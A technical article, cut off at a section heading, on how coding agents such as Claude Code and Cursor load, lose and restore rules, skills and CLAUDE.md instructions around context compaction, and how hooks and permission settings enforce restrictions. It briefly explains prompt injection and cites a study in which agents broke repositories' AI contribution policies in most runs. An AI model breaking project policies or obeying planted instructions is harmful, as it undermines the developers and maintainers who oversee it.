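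According to Anthropic, path-scoped rules and CLAUDE.md files in subdirectories enter the message history when the agent works with the file that triggers them. If the agent opens refund.ts an hour into a session, the cents rule appears near that point in the conversation, perhaps a hundred messages after the root CLAUDE.md. Having the rule near the code may help the model connect the two, but the rule can then be compacted along with the messages around it.

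When a skill is invoked, its body enters the conversation as a single message and stays there. Claude Code doesn't reread the file on later turns. If a developer corrects the skill after it has loaded, the old text stays in the conversation, and the corrected version is added only at the next invocation. If the skill hasn't changed by then, Claude Code adds a short note that it is already loaded instead of a second copy.

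Always-on text is also missing from some parts of a session. Claude Code can hand work to *subagents*, separate model conversations with their own context windows. Its built-in Explore and Plan subagents start without CLAUDE.md, which keeps their context small. If the root CLAUDE.md contains "ignore the legacy folder", Explore can still search that folder and report what it finds. The main agent has the instruction when it receives the report, but may not be able to tell which findings came from the legacy code. The request to the subagent should repeat any instruction that matters for the search.

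### Broken settings and files that are too long

If Claude Code can't parse a rule's frontmatter, it loads the rule as though it had no `paths`. So a typing mistake that breaks the cents rule's frontmatter makes the rule always-on, as it does in Cline. Running `claude --debug` shows the error.

The same approach is riskier for skills. When a skill's frontmatter doesn't parse, Claude Code loads the skill with no fields set. Since `disable-model-invocation` is false by default, the model can then invoke a deployment skill that the developer meant to be manual. Writing the field's name with underscores instead of hyphens has the same result, because Claude Code ignores field names it doesn't recognize. A developer should check after each change that a manual skill is still manual, especially if running it by accident would affect customers.

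Long files receive different treatment depending on when they load. Claude Code includes the whole of a CLAUDE.md that loads at launch, up to 4 MiB, and skips a larger file entirely. Files that load on demand have much lower limits:

| Context window | Limit for each file | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 tokens | 40,000 characters | 10,000 |
| 1 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 200,000 characters | 50,000 |
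| 1 million tokens, later models | 150,000 characters | 37,500 |

The token figures assume four characters per token. These limits apply to path-scoped rules, to CLAUDE.md files in subdirectories and to the files they import. If a file exceeds a limit, the model receives only the beginning and an instruction to read the rest with the Read tool. The end of a file-triggered rule thus becomes agent-requested, and the model may never read it. Before version 2.1.309, Claude Code didn't apply these limits to files that load on demand.

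A CLAUDE.md that imports a long API specification could easily exceed the 40,000-character limit, though few teams will write a rule that long by hand. Splitting a long rule into several files avoids the problem because the limit applies to each file separately, but it doesn't reduce the number of tokens if all the files load.

### Checking what loaded

In Claude Code's fullscreen display, a user needs `/context all` to see every instruction file that loaded at launch. A CLAUDE.md in a subdirectory doesn't appear in that list. When it loads, the terminal shows "Loaded" and the file's path. A listing in `/memory` is weaker evidence that a file loaded, because the command also lists places where a CLAUDE.md could exist but doesn't yet.

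To log each load, developers can use the InstructionsLoaded hook, which receives the reason whenever a CLAUDE.md or rule file enters the context. An invented configuration that logs only file-triggered loads could look like this:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "InstructionsLoaded": [
      {
        "matcher": "path_glob_match|nested_traversal",
        "hooks": [
          { "type": "command", "command": "cat >> ~/loaded-rules.log" }
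        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The first reason in the matcher covers rules with `paths`, and the second covers CLAUDE.md files in subdirectories. Other reasons cover files that load at the start of a session and files that another file imports. The hook can't stop a file from loading or change its text. If the log for the revenue report in src/reports had no entry for the cents rule, that would indicate that the rule never entered the context, so rewording it wouldn't help.

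However, the hook doesn't run when Claude Code reads AGENTS.md directly, so a team that relies on that file could see an empty log and wrongly conclude that the model received no project instructions. The hook runs as usual if a CLAUDE.md imports AGENTS.md. Since version 2.1.280, `/context` and `/memory` have listed an AGENTS.md that Claude Code reads directly.

The InstructionsLoaded hook doesn't cover skills, but PreToolUse runs when the model invokes one, and UserPromptExpansion runs when a user types its name. A team that logs both can count how often each skill is agent-requested and how often it is manual. The `/skill-doctor` command reports how much context each skill uses and how often it is invoked, and flags listed skills that have never been invoked. An unused skill might be unnecessary, or its description might be too vague for the model to invoke it when it applies.

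## What is restored after compaction

A log entry for the cents rule shows that the rule entered the context, but the rule may no longer be there two hours later if Claude Code has compacted the conversation since. When compaction is triggered, the model summarizes the conversation, and Claude Code then rebuilds the context around the summary. Whether the model still has the rule's original wording depends mostly on what Claude Code restores.

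### What triggers compaction

As of November 2026, according to Anthropic, the model and configuration determine when Claude Code automatically compacts a conversation, and users can change that point with a command such as `/autocompact 500k`. Claude Code can also compact an idle conversation. Users can start compaction themselves with `/compact`, or use `/rewind` to summarize only the part of the conversation before or after a chosen message.

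A larger context window delays compaction but doesn't change what it does. A session that stays under the limit of a million-token window may never compact automatically, so a rule that disappears from one developer's context might stay in a colleague's.

*Context Compaction in Claude Code*, a blog post, describes steps that Claude Code tries before summarizing the context because they use fewer resources. If a tool returns more than 50,000 characters, for example, Claude Code saves the full result to disk and keeps only the path and a preview of about 2 KB in the context. An instruction halfway through a document that long could therefore be missing from the context even if the session has never been compacted.

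### What goes into the summary

Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, which simulates a Claude Code session, listed the contents of the summary in May 2026:

- the user's requests and intent
- key technical concepts
- files that the agent examined or changed, with important code snippets
- errors and how the agent fixed them
- pending tasks and current work

Standing restrictions have no category of their own. An instruction such as "Leave the refund code alone today" could count as part of the user's intent, but it isn't a pending task, an error or a piece of code. The model has to identify the restriction as still relevant while condensing hours of work.

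Summaries of the same conversation can also differ between runs, as *A Practical Guide to Claude Code Memory*, another blog post, points out. A developer who finds the restriction intact after one compaction therefore can't assume that the next summary will include it. If each summary independently had a 90% chance of keeping the restriction (an invented figure), it would survive three compactions about 73% of the time.

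In the simulation, the terminal shows the user only a "Conversation compacted" message. According to *Claude Code's Compaction Engine*, a blog post about the program's source code, an agent that was working on its own is told to continue without acknowledging or recapping the summary. This avoids an interruption, but the agent won't list the instructions it still has, so the user loses a chance to notice that one is missing.

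### What Claude Code puts back

Anthropic's May 2026 documentation included a table of what happens to each kind of instruction after compaction. The version below adds conversation-only instructions and the list of available skills, which Anthropic covered elsewhere.

| Instruction | After compaction | How the original text returns |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Unchanged | It never left |
| CLAUDE.md at the project root; rules without `paths` | Present | Claude Code re-reads the files from disk |
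| Auto memory (the model's own notes) | Present | Claude Code re-reads it from disk |
| Rules with `paths` | Lost | The agent works with a matching file |
| CLAUDE.md in a subdirectory | Lost | The agent works with a file in that subdirectory |
| Skills already invoked | Present, up to a limit | Claude Code restores the start of each; invoking a skill again restores the rest |
| List of available skills | Lost, as of July 2026 | Users can still invoke a skill by name |
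| Conversation-only instruction | Only what the summary includes | The user types it again |

Hooks don't appear here because they run as code and have no text in the context to lose.

"Lost" refers to the original text. The summary may still paraphrase a scoped rule, since the rule was part of the conversation that the model summarized. A good paraphrase would be enough for the cents rule, but the summary is much less likely to preserve all of a rule with twelve exceptions.

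The difference comes from how the text entered the conversation. Anthropic explains that path-scoped rules and nested CLAUDE.md files are part of the message history, so compaction summarizes them along with everything else. At startup, Claude Code reads a fixed set of locations that doesn't depend on the task, so it can read them again after compaction without any information about the session.

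This explanation is slightly incomplete, because a scoped rule is also a file on disk. Claude Code could record which scoped rules had loaded and re-read them, much as it does with invoked skills. The text of CLAUDE.md also reaches the model as a user message, so being in a message doesn't by itself cause an instruction to be lost. Leaving scoped rules out is better understood as a design choice. A reasonable argument for it is that if the agent finished the payments work an hour ago and is now editing the documentation, reloading the cents rule would waste tokens, although the rule would have stayed in the conversation without compaction.

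The choice works badly when the agent is in the middle of the payments work. Anthropic advises removing `paths` from any rule that must persist, or moving the rule to the root CLAUDE.md. Either change makes the rule always-on, so it is restored reliably, but the developer loses the token savings of conditional loading.

Re-reading from disk also means the restored text can differ from the text at the start of the session. If a developer corrects the root CLAUDE.md mid-session, the model should have the corrected version after the next compaction. The source code supports this. *A Practical Guide to Claude Code Memory* reports that compaction clears the program's stored copy of these files, which forces a fresh read. This could surprise someone who has switched to an old branch during the session, because that branch's CLAUDE.md would replace the one the agent started with.

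Anthropic's table mentions only the CLAUDE.md at the project root, but the simulation also reloads the user's global file. It doesn't cover files in the directories between the root and the directory where the developer starts Claude Code. Since those files also load at launch, they probably return the same way. If so, packages/billing/CLAUDE.md comes back automatically when the developer starts Claude Code inside packages/billing. If the developer starts at the root, it comes back only after Claude works with another file in packages/billing.

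### Limits on restored skills

After the summary, Claude Code restores the first 5,000 tokens of each skill's most recent invocation, up to 25,000 tokens across all skills, according to Anthropic. It starts with the most recently invoked skill and works backwards, so those invoked least recently may not be restored.

Five skills of 5,000 tokens or more use the whole budget, so if the agent has invoked six, the least recently invoked one is dropped. Order of use is a poor guide to importance. A team's coding conventions, invoked at the start of the day and relevant to every edit, would be dropped before a commit procedure that the agent used once and has finished with. Invoking the conventions skill again should move it to the front, because Claude Code orders skills by their most recent invocation.

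A skill can exceed the per-skill limit even if it follows Anthropic's recommendation to keep SKILL.md under 500 lines. At 60 characters per line and four characters per token, a 500-line file has about 7,500 tokens, and compaction would remove the last third. Anthropic therefore advises putting the most important instructions near the top. Release procedures often end with checks, such as confirming that the new version is running, so a skill of that length that lists the steps in order would lose those checks.

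Reference files in a skill's folder have less protection from compaction. If SKILL.md includes an instruction to read a separate list of API conventions, the agent loads that list into the conversation as ordinary file contents. The documented limits apply to the text of SKILL.md, with no indication that Claude Code also restores the list.

A skill can also declare hooks in its frontmatter. Anthropic says Claude Code registers them when the skill is invoked and keeps running them for the rest of the session. A hook that blocks edits to generated files should therefore keep working even after compaction drops the skill's text to stay within the budget.

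### Whether the list of skills returns

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that the list of available skills is the only startup content that doesn't return after `/compact`, and that only skills already invoked are preserved. The French version of the page, *Explorez la fenêtre de contexte*, still included this statement in July.

If that is how Claude Code works, compaction in effect makes every skill the agent hasn't used yet manual. Suppose the cents rule is a skill, and the agent spends the morning on the sign-in page. The skill's description is in the context, but the agent has no reason to open the skill. After compaction, the agent starts on refunds with neither the description nor the body in the context. To use the skill, it would now need the user, the summary or another instruction to mention it.

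Later documentation makes this less certain. In October 2026, Anthropic told users that every skill in the list adds to the context on every turn. If the list were still missing after a compaction, that would be wrong for the turns that follow. But the sentence comes from advice about finding unused skills, so its writer may not have had compaction in mind. The November version of the context-window page says that "most" startup content reloads, so the skill list could still be an exception.

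A developer can add a line to the root CLAUDE.md such as "Before changing payment code, use the money skill". Claude Code re-reads that file after compaction, so the line returns even if the list of skills doesn't. Cognition recommends the same arrangement for a different reason.

### A worked example

*Explore the context window* simulates a session in which a developer asks Claude Code to fix a sign-in bug. The agent reads four files, two of which trigger scoped rules, one about API conventions (380 tokens) and one about tests (290 tokens). The developer then asks for a second fix, which a subagent researches, and invokes a manual skill (620 tokens) to commit the changes. Finally, the developer runs `/compact`.

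| Part of the context | Tokens before | Tokens after, in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, environment details, names of external tools | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| Auto memory | 680 | 680 |
| Global CLAUDE.md | 320 | 320 |
| Project CLAUDE.md | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| List of skills | 450 | 0 |
| Two scoped rules | 670 | 0 |
| Manual skill | 620 | 0 |
| Rest of the conversation | 13,085 | 0 |
| Summary | 0 | 1,725 |
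| **Total** | **22,225** | **9,125** |

Anthropic notes that the numbers are illustrative. For example, the summary size set in the simulation's code, 12% of the conversation it replaces, is an assumption.

The simulation also leaves out the manual skill after compaction, although, according to the table on the same page, Claude Code restores invoked skills. The skill is 620 tokens, well within the limits. Including it brings the total to 9,745 tokens.

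Before compaction, the context held 3,860 tokens of human-written instructions, counting both CLAUDE.md files, the list of skills, the two scoped rules and the manual skill. Afterwards it held 2,740, because compaction dropped the scoped rules and the list of skills. Those 1,120 tokens were only 5% of the original context, so dropping them freed little space. Most of the freed space came from file contents, command output and the agent's own messages.

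The agent is also likely to need at least one of the missing rules soon. If a test fails after the commit, the agent would naturally edit auth.test.ts next, but the testing rule is no longer in its context.

### Recently modified files, and the rules that go with them

By November 2026, Anthropic's documentation said that Claude Code also re-reads up to five files right after compaction, choosing the most recently modified of those the agent has read or edited in the session. If a file is over 5,000 tokens, Claude Code restores only its path. The terminal shows "Read" for a file whose contents were restored and "Referenced file" for one restored only as a path.

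All four files in the worked example are small enough to restore in full, and together they have 6,900 tokens. If the agent changed no other files, restoring them raises the total after compaction from 9,745 to 16,645 tokens, so compaction frees about 5,600 tokens instead of 12,500. The effect is large only because the session is short. Restoring files can add at most 25,000 tokens, which is small in a session that has filled a 200,000-token window.

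*Claude Code's Compaction Engine* describes this step differently. In its account, Claude Code restores the five most recently *read* files, with a combined limit of 50,000 tokens. Five files of at most 5,000 tokens each cannot reach that limit, so the post and the documentation probably describe different versions.

The difference between "read" and "modified" can matter for instructions. Suppose CLAUDE.md mentions `docs/payments.md` in backticks, and the agent opened that file before starting on refunds. Under the rule in the blog post, the file might be restored because the agent read it recently. Under the documented rule, the source files that the agent has been editing will usually be restored instead.

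Anthropic doesn't specify whether re-reading a file also reloads the scoped rules that match it. They might reload, because a scoped rule loads when the agent reads a matching file, and the terminal labels the restored file "Read". However, Claude Code performs this read itself, without the model calling the Read tool. In the documentation, Anthropic also warns, right after describing the re-reading, that compaction summarizes scoped rules away, and advises developers to remove `paths` from rules that must persist. That advice would be less necessary if rules returned with their files, so it is safer to assume that they don't.

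If these re-reads don't trigger rules, they could delay a rule's return. For example, compaction might happen halfway through a change to src/payments/refund.ts. Without the re-read, the agent would probably open the file again before continuing, which would load the cents rule in time. With the file's contents already restored, the agent can edit it right away, in which case the rule loads too late, as it does for newly created files.

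Developers can check this in their own version with the InstructionsLoaded hook. In a session where a scoped rule has loaded and the agent has edited a matching file, they can run `/compact` and see whether a new entry appears in the log before the agent uses another tool. Until then, asking the agent to read a matching file after each compaction is an easy precaution.

### Keeping an instruction that exists only in the conversation

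If an instruction given only in conversation needs to persist, Anthropic advises users to add it to CLAUDE.md, which they can do by asking the agent to "add this to CLAUDE.md". This works well for a convention the whole team should follow. It works much less well for a temporary instruction such as "leave the refund code alone today", because the file is shared and someone has to remember to delete the line tomorrow.

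When a user asks Claude Code to "remember" something, it saves the information to auto memory instead, which also returns after compaction, but only partly. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index file, MEMORY.md, whichever comes first, and the model opens more detailed notes as needed. If the index contains "limits on refund work" and the details are in a separate file, the restriction has become agent-requested.

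For temporary instructions, a hook may be the better option. The SessionStart hook runs when a session starts and again after each compaction, and Claude Code adds the plain text that it prints to the context. Anthropic recommends limiting it to compaction with the matcher `compact` to restore critical details. An invented configuration could look like this:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "SessionStart": [
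      {
        "matcher": "compact",
        "hooks": [
          { "type": "command", "command": "cat ~/todays-limits.txt" }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The developer writes "Leave the refund code alone" in todays-limits.txt and also types it in the chat, since this hook doesn't run at the start of the session. After each compaction, the hook gives the model the exact sentence again, whatever the summary contains. To prevent edits to that code, the developer would need a hook that blocks them.

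### How other agents keep their instructions

How a harness builds each request determines whether it has to restore instructions after compaction. If it keeps the instruction files separate from the messages and adds them to every request, summarizing the messages doesn't change the instructions. If it inserts the instructions into the conversation only once, it has to insert them again after compaction or rely on the summary to preserve them.

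Cascade, the original agent in Devin Desktop, kept always-on rules and the descriptions of agent-requested rules in the system prompt, so summarizing the messages should have left both in place. In Claude Code, by contrast, an unused skill's description could disappear. The text of Cascade's file-triggered and manual rules probably entered the conversation later, in which case a summary could replace it.

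Zed's skill descriptions are also in the system prompt, so they should survive compaction. The same may be true of Cursor's rule names and descriptions, though the forum post about version 0.45 is weak evidence for current versions. After compaction, the context may contain only a sentence about InvoiceList.tsx, and it is unclear from Cursor's documentation whether that mention is enough to keep the file-triggered React rule attached.

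After compaction, the open-source coding agent OpenCode sends the model only the latest completed summary and the messages that follow it, according to *How does context compaction work?*, a forum answer that quotes the agent's source code. An instruction that the user typed before the summary is lost unless the summary repeats it.

OpenCode also clears old tool outputs. It keeps roughly the most recent 40,000 tokens of them and replaces older outputs with a short note that they have been cleared. This can remove instructions that the model read with a file-reading tool. If the agent reads docs/payments.md and later tool calls produce another 45,000 tokens of output, the conventions in that file may be gone from the context even though nothing has been summarized. The model can still see the note, so it has some reason to open the file again. Clearing and summarization both work on messages,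 so neither would remove instructions that the harness adds separately to each request.

Codex takes its instructions from a fixed set of AGENTS.md files. It could re-read them after compaction, as Claude Code does with its own instruction files, but having a fixed set alone doesn't show that it does. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has the model check its own summary. This check could catch a forgotten request, but a summary that passes may still paraphrase a rule whose exact wording matters.

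Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and Mistral Vibe are open source, so developers can check how their version handles compaction by reading the code that adds instruction files to the model's input. If that code runs for every request, compaction can't remove the files. If it runs only at the start of a session, it should run again after the summary. Otherwise, the instructions remain only if the model included them in the summary.

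It's also possible to test any agent without reading its code. A developer can put a harmless phrase such as "project colour: green" in the instruction file, start a session, and then change "green" to "blue" in the file. They ask for the colour before and after compacting, telling the agent each time not to open any files:

| Answer before | Answer after | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | Blue | The harness reads the file for every request |
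| Green | Blue | The harness re-reads the file after compaction |
| Green | Green | The harness kept its first copy, or the summary included the phrase |
| Green | No answer | The instruction was lost |

The developer should repeat the test a few times, since the colour may appear in some summaries but not others. A separate test for a file-triggered rule is also useful, because an agent that restores its always-on files may not restore file-triggered ones.

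## Which choices belong to users, administrators, the tool and the model

Several decisions affect whether the cents rule is in the context when the agent changes a refund. A developer sets the rule's pattern, the model chooses which files to open, and the harness compares their paths with the pattern. After compaction, the harness also determines which texts are put back into the context. The table lists these and related decisions.

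| Decision | Who or what makes it | Who or what else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | A developer or administrator | The model, if someone asks it for a draft |
| Assigning the mode | Whoever writes the frontmatter or chooses the file's location | The harness, through its default for files that declare no mode |
| Firing a file trigger | The harness | The model, by choosing which files to open; the user, by naming a file |
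| Opening a described rule | The model | The author of the description |
| Calling a manual rule | The user | Anyone who told the user that the rule exists |
| Reading the cut part of a long file | The model | The harness, which sets the limit and adds a note about the missing part |
| Starting compaction | The harness or the user | In Claude Code, a hook that blocks it |
| Choosing what a summary keeps | The model | The user, through instructions for the summary |
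| Restoring text after compaction | The harness | A developer, through a hook that adds text |
| Following the rule | The model | The author, by wording it clearly |
| Blocking a forbidden action | The harness | The developer or administrator who configured the block |

### Triggers, descriptions and the user's memory

The harness activates a file-triggered rule by matching file paths, but the model usually chooses those files, so activation is less deterministic than it looks. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that they don't need to specify which files to read.

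Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a rounding error in refunds. If the agent opens src/payments/refund.ts, the cents rule loads. If it instead finds a faulty function in src/shared/round.ts through a search and edits only that file, the rule never loads. The agent could take either route in different sessions, even with the same request.

The model chooses files to solve the task. Nothing in its context shows that a rule depends on the choice, so it isn't making a decision about the rule. The developer can fix this by adding src/shared to the pattern or by mentioning a payment file in the request.

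The model decides whether to open an agent-requested rule, but whoever writes the rule's description determines what information the model has about the rule when it decides. The description "Payment conventions" gives a model that is editing round.ts little reason to open the rule. "Use when storing, rounding or displaying amounts of money" is a much better description because it mentions rounding.

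Manual mode depends on the user remembering the rule, which made it a poor choice for the migrations rule. A colleague who joined last week probably won't know the rule's name, and an agent that runs overnight has no user to type it. Manual mode works better for a deployment procedure, since a person who wants to deploy already has a reason to call it.

### When the model writes the rule or sets its mode

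In Cursor, a developer can type `/create-rule` and describe the rule they want. According to Cursor, the agent then writes the file, including its frontmatter, and saves it in `.cursor/rules`. Unless the developer specifies a mode, the model effectively chooses one. The request "Make a rule that we store money in cents" could reasonably produce an always-on rule or one with the pattern `src/payments/**`, but only the always-on rule would cover a revenue report in `src/reports`. The developer should check the frontmatter as well as the wording before committing the file.

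Claude Code's `/init` command lets the model choose the content of always-on instructions. The model analyzes the project and drafts a CLAUDE.md with the build commands, test instructions and conventions it finds. Everything in the file is always-on because the file goes at the project root. If a CLAUDE.md already exists, `/init` suggests improvements instead of overwriting it.

Users can turn on a newer version of `/init` by setting the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_NEW_INIT=1`. This version gives them more control by asking whether to set up CLAUDE.md files, skills or hooks, then showing a proposal before writing anything. A developer can use that step to move a long release procedure out of CLAUDE.md and into a skill.

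The model has the most freedom in auto memory. Anthropic lists four kinds of notes that Claude Code's model saves for itself:

- the user's role, expertise and preferences
- corrections from the user and approaches the user confirmed
- ongoing work, deadlines and decisions that the code and its history don't show
- where to find information outside the project, such as an issue tracker

The model judges whether a fact would be useful in a future conversation and skips anything it can work out from the code or that CLAUDE.md already covers. It also decides how to organize the notes. If the index file approaches its size limit, Claude Code reminds the model to shorten it by moving details elsewhere and merging or removing old entries. If it exceeds the limit, Claude Code returns an error with an instruction to rewrite the file.

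A correction such as "store refunds in cents" reaches a later session only if the model chose to save it, and the details may be in a file that the model has to open. Auto memory is on by default in local sessions, but the user can inspect and edit all the saved notes through `/memory` or turn auto memory off. The notes stay on one machine, so a colleague's agent won't have the correction.

As of July 2026, Cascade in Devin Desktop could create memories without being asked and retrieved them when it judged them relevant, so the model controlled both a memory's content and its activation. Users could also ask Cascade to create a specific memory, which let them choose the content but not when Cascade would retrieve it.

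Claude Code also adds built-in instructions that neither the user nor the model wrote. If an agent adds a co-author line to a commit and no project file includes that instruction, the line may come from the built-in ones. Anthropic warns that commit or pull request rules in CLAUDE.md can compete with the built-in instructions, and recommends turning the built-in instructions off with the `includeGitInstructions` setting.

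### What administrators can require

Administrators can make a rule hard to remove, but the three products differ in how they treat conflicts with other rules.

| | Cursor's team rules | Devin Desktop's system rules (July 2026) | Claude Code's managed CLAUDE.md |
|---|---|---|---|
| How administrators install them | Team dashboard | System folder on each machine | System folder or managed settings |
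| Whether developers can remove them | Only if the administrator hasn't enforced the rule | Not without administrator permissions | They can't exclude the file, but can start a session with CLAUDE.md loading off |
| What happens in a conflict | Team rules take precedence over project and user rules | System rules don't override user-defined rules | No stated winner |

Cursor offers team rules on its Team and Enterprise plans. An administrator can save a rule as a draft, enable it for everyone, or enable and enforce it. Developers can switch off a rule that is enabled but not enforced. Administrators can make a team rule file-triggered by giving it a file pattern. Without a pattern, the rule is always-on and applies to every conversation.

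Cursor merges all applicable rules and gives team rules precedence over project rules, and project rules precedence over user rules. It doesn't explain how it applies this order. If a team rule requires whole cents and a project rule requires decimals, the model presumably has to resolve the conflict, as in Claude Code, perhaps guided by an instruction about which source takes priority.

Rules, even enforced team rules, have no effect on Cursor Tab, which completes code as the developer types. A developer who accepts a suggestion with a decimal amount could break the cents rule without involving the agent.

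Cognition recommends Devin Desktop's system rules for enforcing coding standards and security policies, but says they add context without overriding user-defined rules. A system rule against sending customer data to outside services could therefore appear in the context alongside a personal rule that permits it. The administrator can guarantee that the system rule is present, but this falls well short of enforcing it.

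Claude Code's managed CLAUDE.md applies to every user and project on a machine. Developers in large repositories can use the `claudeMdExcludes` setting to skip other teams' files, but not the managed file. However, starting a session with CLAUDE.md loading turned off skips the managed file too.

Administrators can also remove instructions. They can add `claudeMdExcludes` patterns to managed settings, which Claude Code combines with the developer's own patterns, or set "Project instructions" so that Claude Code reads only the organization's managed instructions. If an agent stops following a committed CLAUDE.md, the team may need to ask its administrator about these settings, because they don't appear in the repository.

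### How users can steer a summary

During automatic compaction in Claude Code, the model has to infer which parts of the conversation matter. Before automatic compaction starts, a user can guide the summary by running `/compact` with instructions, such as `/compact keep the restriction on refund code word for word`. `/autocompact` changes when automatic compaction starts but does not affect what the summary contains.

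Anthropic suggests putting instructions that should apply to every summary in a "Compact Instructions" section of CLAUDE.md. Since the team shares that file, a general request works best there, such as "Quote any restrictions the user has stated". This request can keep a temporary restriction in the summary when the restriction doesn't belong in the file.

Users can also choose which messages to summarize. After running `/rewind` and selecting an earlier message, they can pick one of two options:

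- **Summarize from here** replaces the selected message and everything after it. A restriction typed at the start of the day stays in its original wording.
- **Summarize up to here** replaces everything before the selected message and keeps the rest. The same restriction then survives only if the summary includes it.

According to Anthropic, users can highlight either summary option with the arrow keys and type instructions for it. Pressing the option's number key starts the summary immediately, without instructions. The original messages remain in the session transcript on disk, so the agent can still look up a detail if something prompts it to.

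A PreCompact hook can supply instructions automatically. Claude Code runs it before compaction and passes the text it prints to the model as instructions for the summary, up to 10,000 characters. An invented configuration could look like this:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreCompact": [
      {
        "matcher": "auto",
        "hooks": [
          { "type": "command", "command": "echo 'Quote every restriction the user has stated.'" }
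        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The matcher limits the hook to automatic compaction, when the user can't type what the summary should focus on. The model still writes the summary and may leave out a restriction. To check, a developer can add a PostCompact hook, which receives the finished summary and can save it to a file but can't change it.

A PreCompact hook can also block compaction, but this is mainly useful for delaying it briefly. If Claude Code was compacting before the conversation reached the limit, the conversation continues uncompacted. If the model's API had already rejected the conversation as too long, the current request fails, according to Anthropic.

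The developer controls the exact wording of text that the SessionStart hook adds back after compaction, but the model still has to treat that text as legitimate. Anthropic advises writing hook text as statements of fact, because text that resembles a system command from outside the conversation can trigger the model's defences against *prompt injection*, an attack that plants instructions in material the agent reads. The model may then show the text to the user instead of using it. "The refund code is frozen today" is therefore probably safer in a hook than "Leave the refund code alone".

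Cursor gives users less control during compaction. According to Cursor's *Hooks*, its preCompact hook can't block or change compaction. It can show the user a message, so a developer could have it display "Repeat today's restrictions". The sessionStart hook can add context to a new conversation, but Cursor doesn't describe it as running again after compaction.

### Text as guidance, code as enforcement

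Vendors describe rules as guidance. Cursor allows companies to use enforced team rules in compliance work, but warns that "AI guidance should not be your only security control". Anthropic recommends the managed CLAUDE.md for behavioural guidance and managed settings for technical enforcement, because Claude Code applies those settings regardless of the model's output.

One of Cursor's sample rules shows the difference. It tells the agent never to modify files in dist/ or build/. The model has to receive that sentence and act on it. In Claude Code, a developer can instead deny the edits in a settings file:

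```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Edit(dist/**)", "Edit(build/**)"]
  }
}
```

A PreToolUse hook can do the same job with a script. When the model requests an edit to dist/app.js, Claude Code first passes the path to the script. If the path is on the script's list of protected files, the script exits with code 2, and Claude Code cancels the edit and sends the script's message to the model. The written rule is still worth keeping, because without it the restriction enters the model's context only after a failed attempt.

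Hooks also apply where the written instructions may be missing. Claude Code runs them for subagents' tool calls, including calls from built-in subagents that start without CLAUDE.md.

Code can enforce a rule only if it can detect violations. Comparing file paths is enough to protect dist/, but checking whether an amount is in whole cents requires some understanding of the program. A linter (a program that checks code against fixed rules) or a test could catch some violations. Claude Code and Cursor also offer hooks that run at fixed moments and have a language model do the check, but the result then depends on a model's judgment again.

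A hook can also miss the action it is meant to stop. Anthropic points out that a hook limited to the Edit and Write tools doesn't catch file changes that agents make through shell commands. Path-scoped rules have the same gap. To cover shell edits, Anthropic suggests a hook that scans the working files at the end of each turn, though this finds a forbidden change only after the agent has made it.

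Hooks can also fail. If a Cursor hook crashes, times out or returns invalid output, the action proceeds unless the developer has set `failClosed: true`. Many hook failures in Claude Code also let the action proceed unless `onFailure` is set to `"block"`. A typo in a hook script could therefore leave `dist/` unprotected. Claude Code's `if` filter, which limits a hook to certain commands, is approximate, so Anthropic recommends permission rules for anything that must always be denied. A hook that approves an action can't override a deny rule.

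Permission modes, which determine what Claude Code can do without asking, give weaker protection than permission rules. In manual mode, the user approves file edits and shell commands. In auto mode, the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions since version 2.1.283, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. The classifier might not block an edit to dist/, so a team that wants to prevent such edits needs an explicit rule.

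Administrators can install hooks that developers can't switch off. In Claude Code, a developer's `disableAllHooks` setting has no effect on managed hooks. GitHub Copilot has similar policy hooks, which users can't modify. According to GitHub's *hooks reference*, the policy files on systems such as Linux and macOS must be owned by root and writable only by root.

Cursor can distribute hooks to Enterprise teams from its dashboard. In *Enterprise-managed hooks not showing*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reported that such hooks didn't appear, even after a restart. The reply acknowledged known problems and suggested adding the hooks to the project or the user's home directory in the meantime. That might get the hooks working, but developers can normally edit files in both places, so the administrator would lose control over them.

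Administrators can also disable a developer's own safeguards. Claude Code's `allowManagedHooksOnly` setting stops user and project hooks from running, including a PreCompact hook used to request that restrictions be quoted and a SessionStart hook used to restore them. Unless the administrator adds equivalent hooks to the managed settings, the developer must rely on "Compact Instructions" in CLAUDE.md or retype the restriction after each compaction.

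## Experiments on whether conditional instructions reach the model

A written rule, unlike a hook, works only if its text is in the model's context. Vendor documentation describes the conditions for loading a rule but not how often agents meet them. Researchers have begun to measure this by running agents many times on prepared tasks and checking the session records.

Skills are easier to track than file-triggered rules because the model has to make a tool call to open a skill. *Cortex*, a paper on pruning the rules and skills of coding agents, uses session records that have no separate entry for file-triggered rules. It therefore counts a rule as loaded if the agent read a matching file or the request named a matching file with @. A log from Claude Code's InstructionsLoaded hook would be more direct evidence.

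### Instructions that nothing loads

Many open-source projects now have policies on AI-generated contributions. Some ban them, while others require contributors to disclose AI use, run certain checks or leave a step to a human. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave agents 106 issues to fix from 49 repositories with such policies. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 in Codex, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode.

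In 347 runs without a reminder, the agents opened the file containing the relevant policy only 12 times (3.5%). This count excludes cases where the harness loads the policy file automatically. The agents broke the policy in 248 runs, and in 242 of those they had never opened the file.

These policies had no activation mode, since no description of them appeared in the context and no file pattern triggered them. A human contributor would probably look for CONTRIBUTING.md out of habit, but an agent with an issue to fix has no particular reason to. The 3.5% therefore reflects instructions that a team wrote down but did nothing else to deliver. Agent-requested rules should do better, since the model's context at least includes their descriptions.

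Yang and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to AGENTS.md saying that contributions had to comply with the repository's AI policy, without saying where the policy was. With Sonnet 4.6, the share of runs with a correct disclosure stayed at 37%. Pasting the disclosure clause itself into AGENTS.md raised it to 77%. A reminder that named the policy file might have worked better, but they didn't test one.

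### Four conventions and a scripted developer

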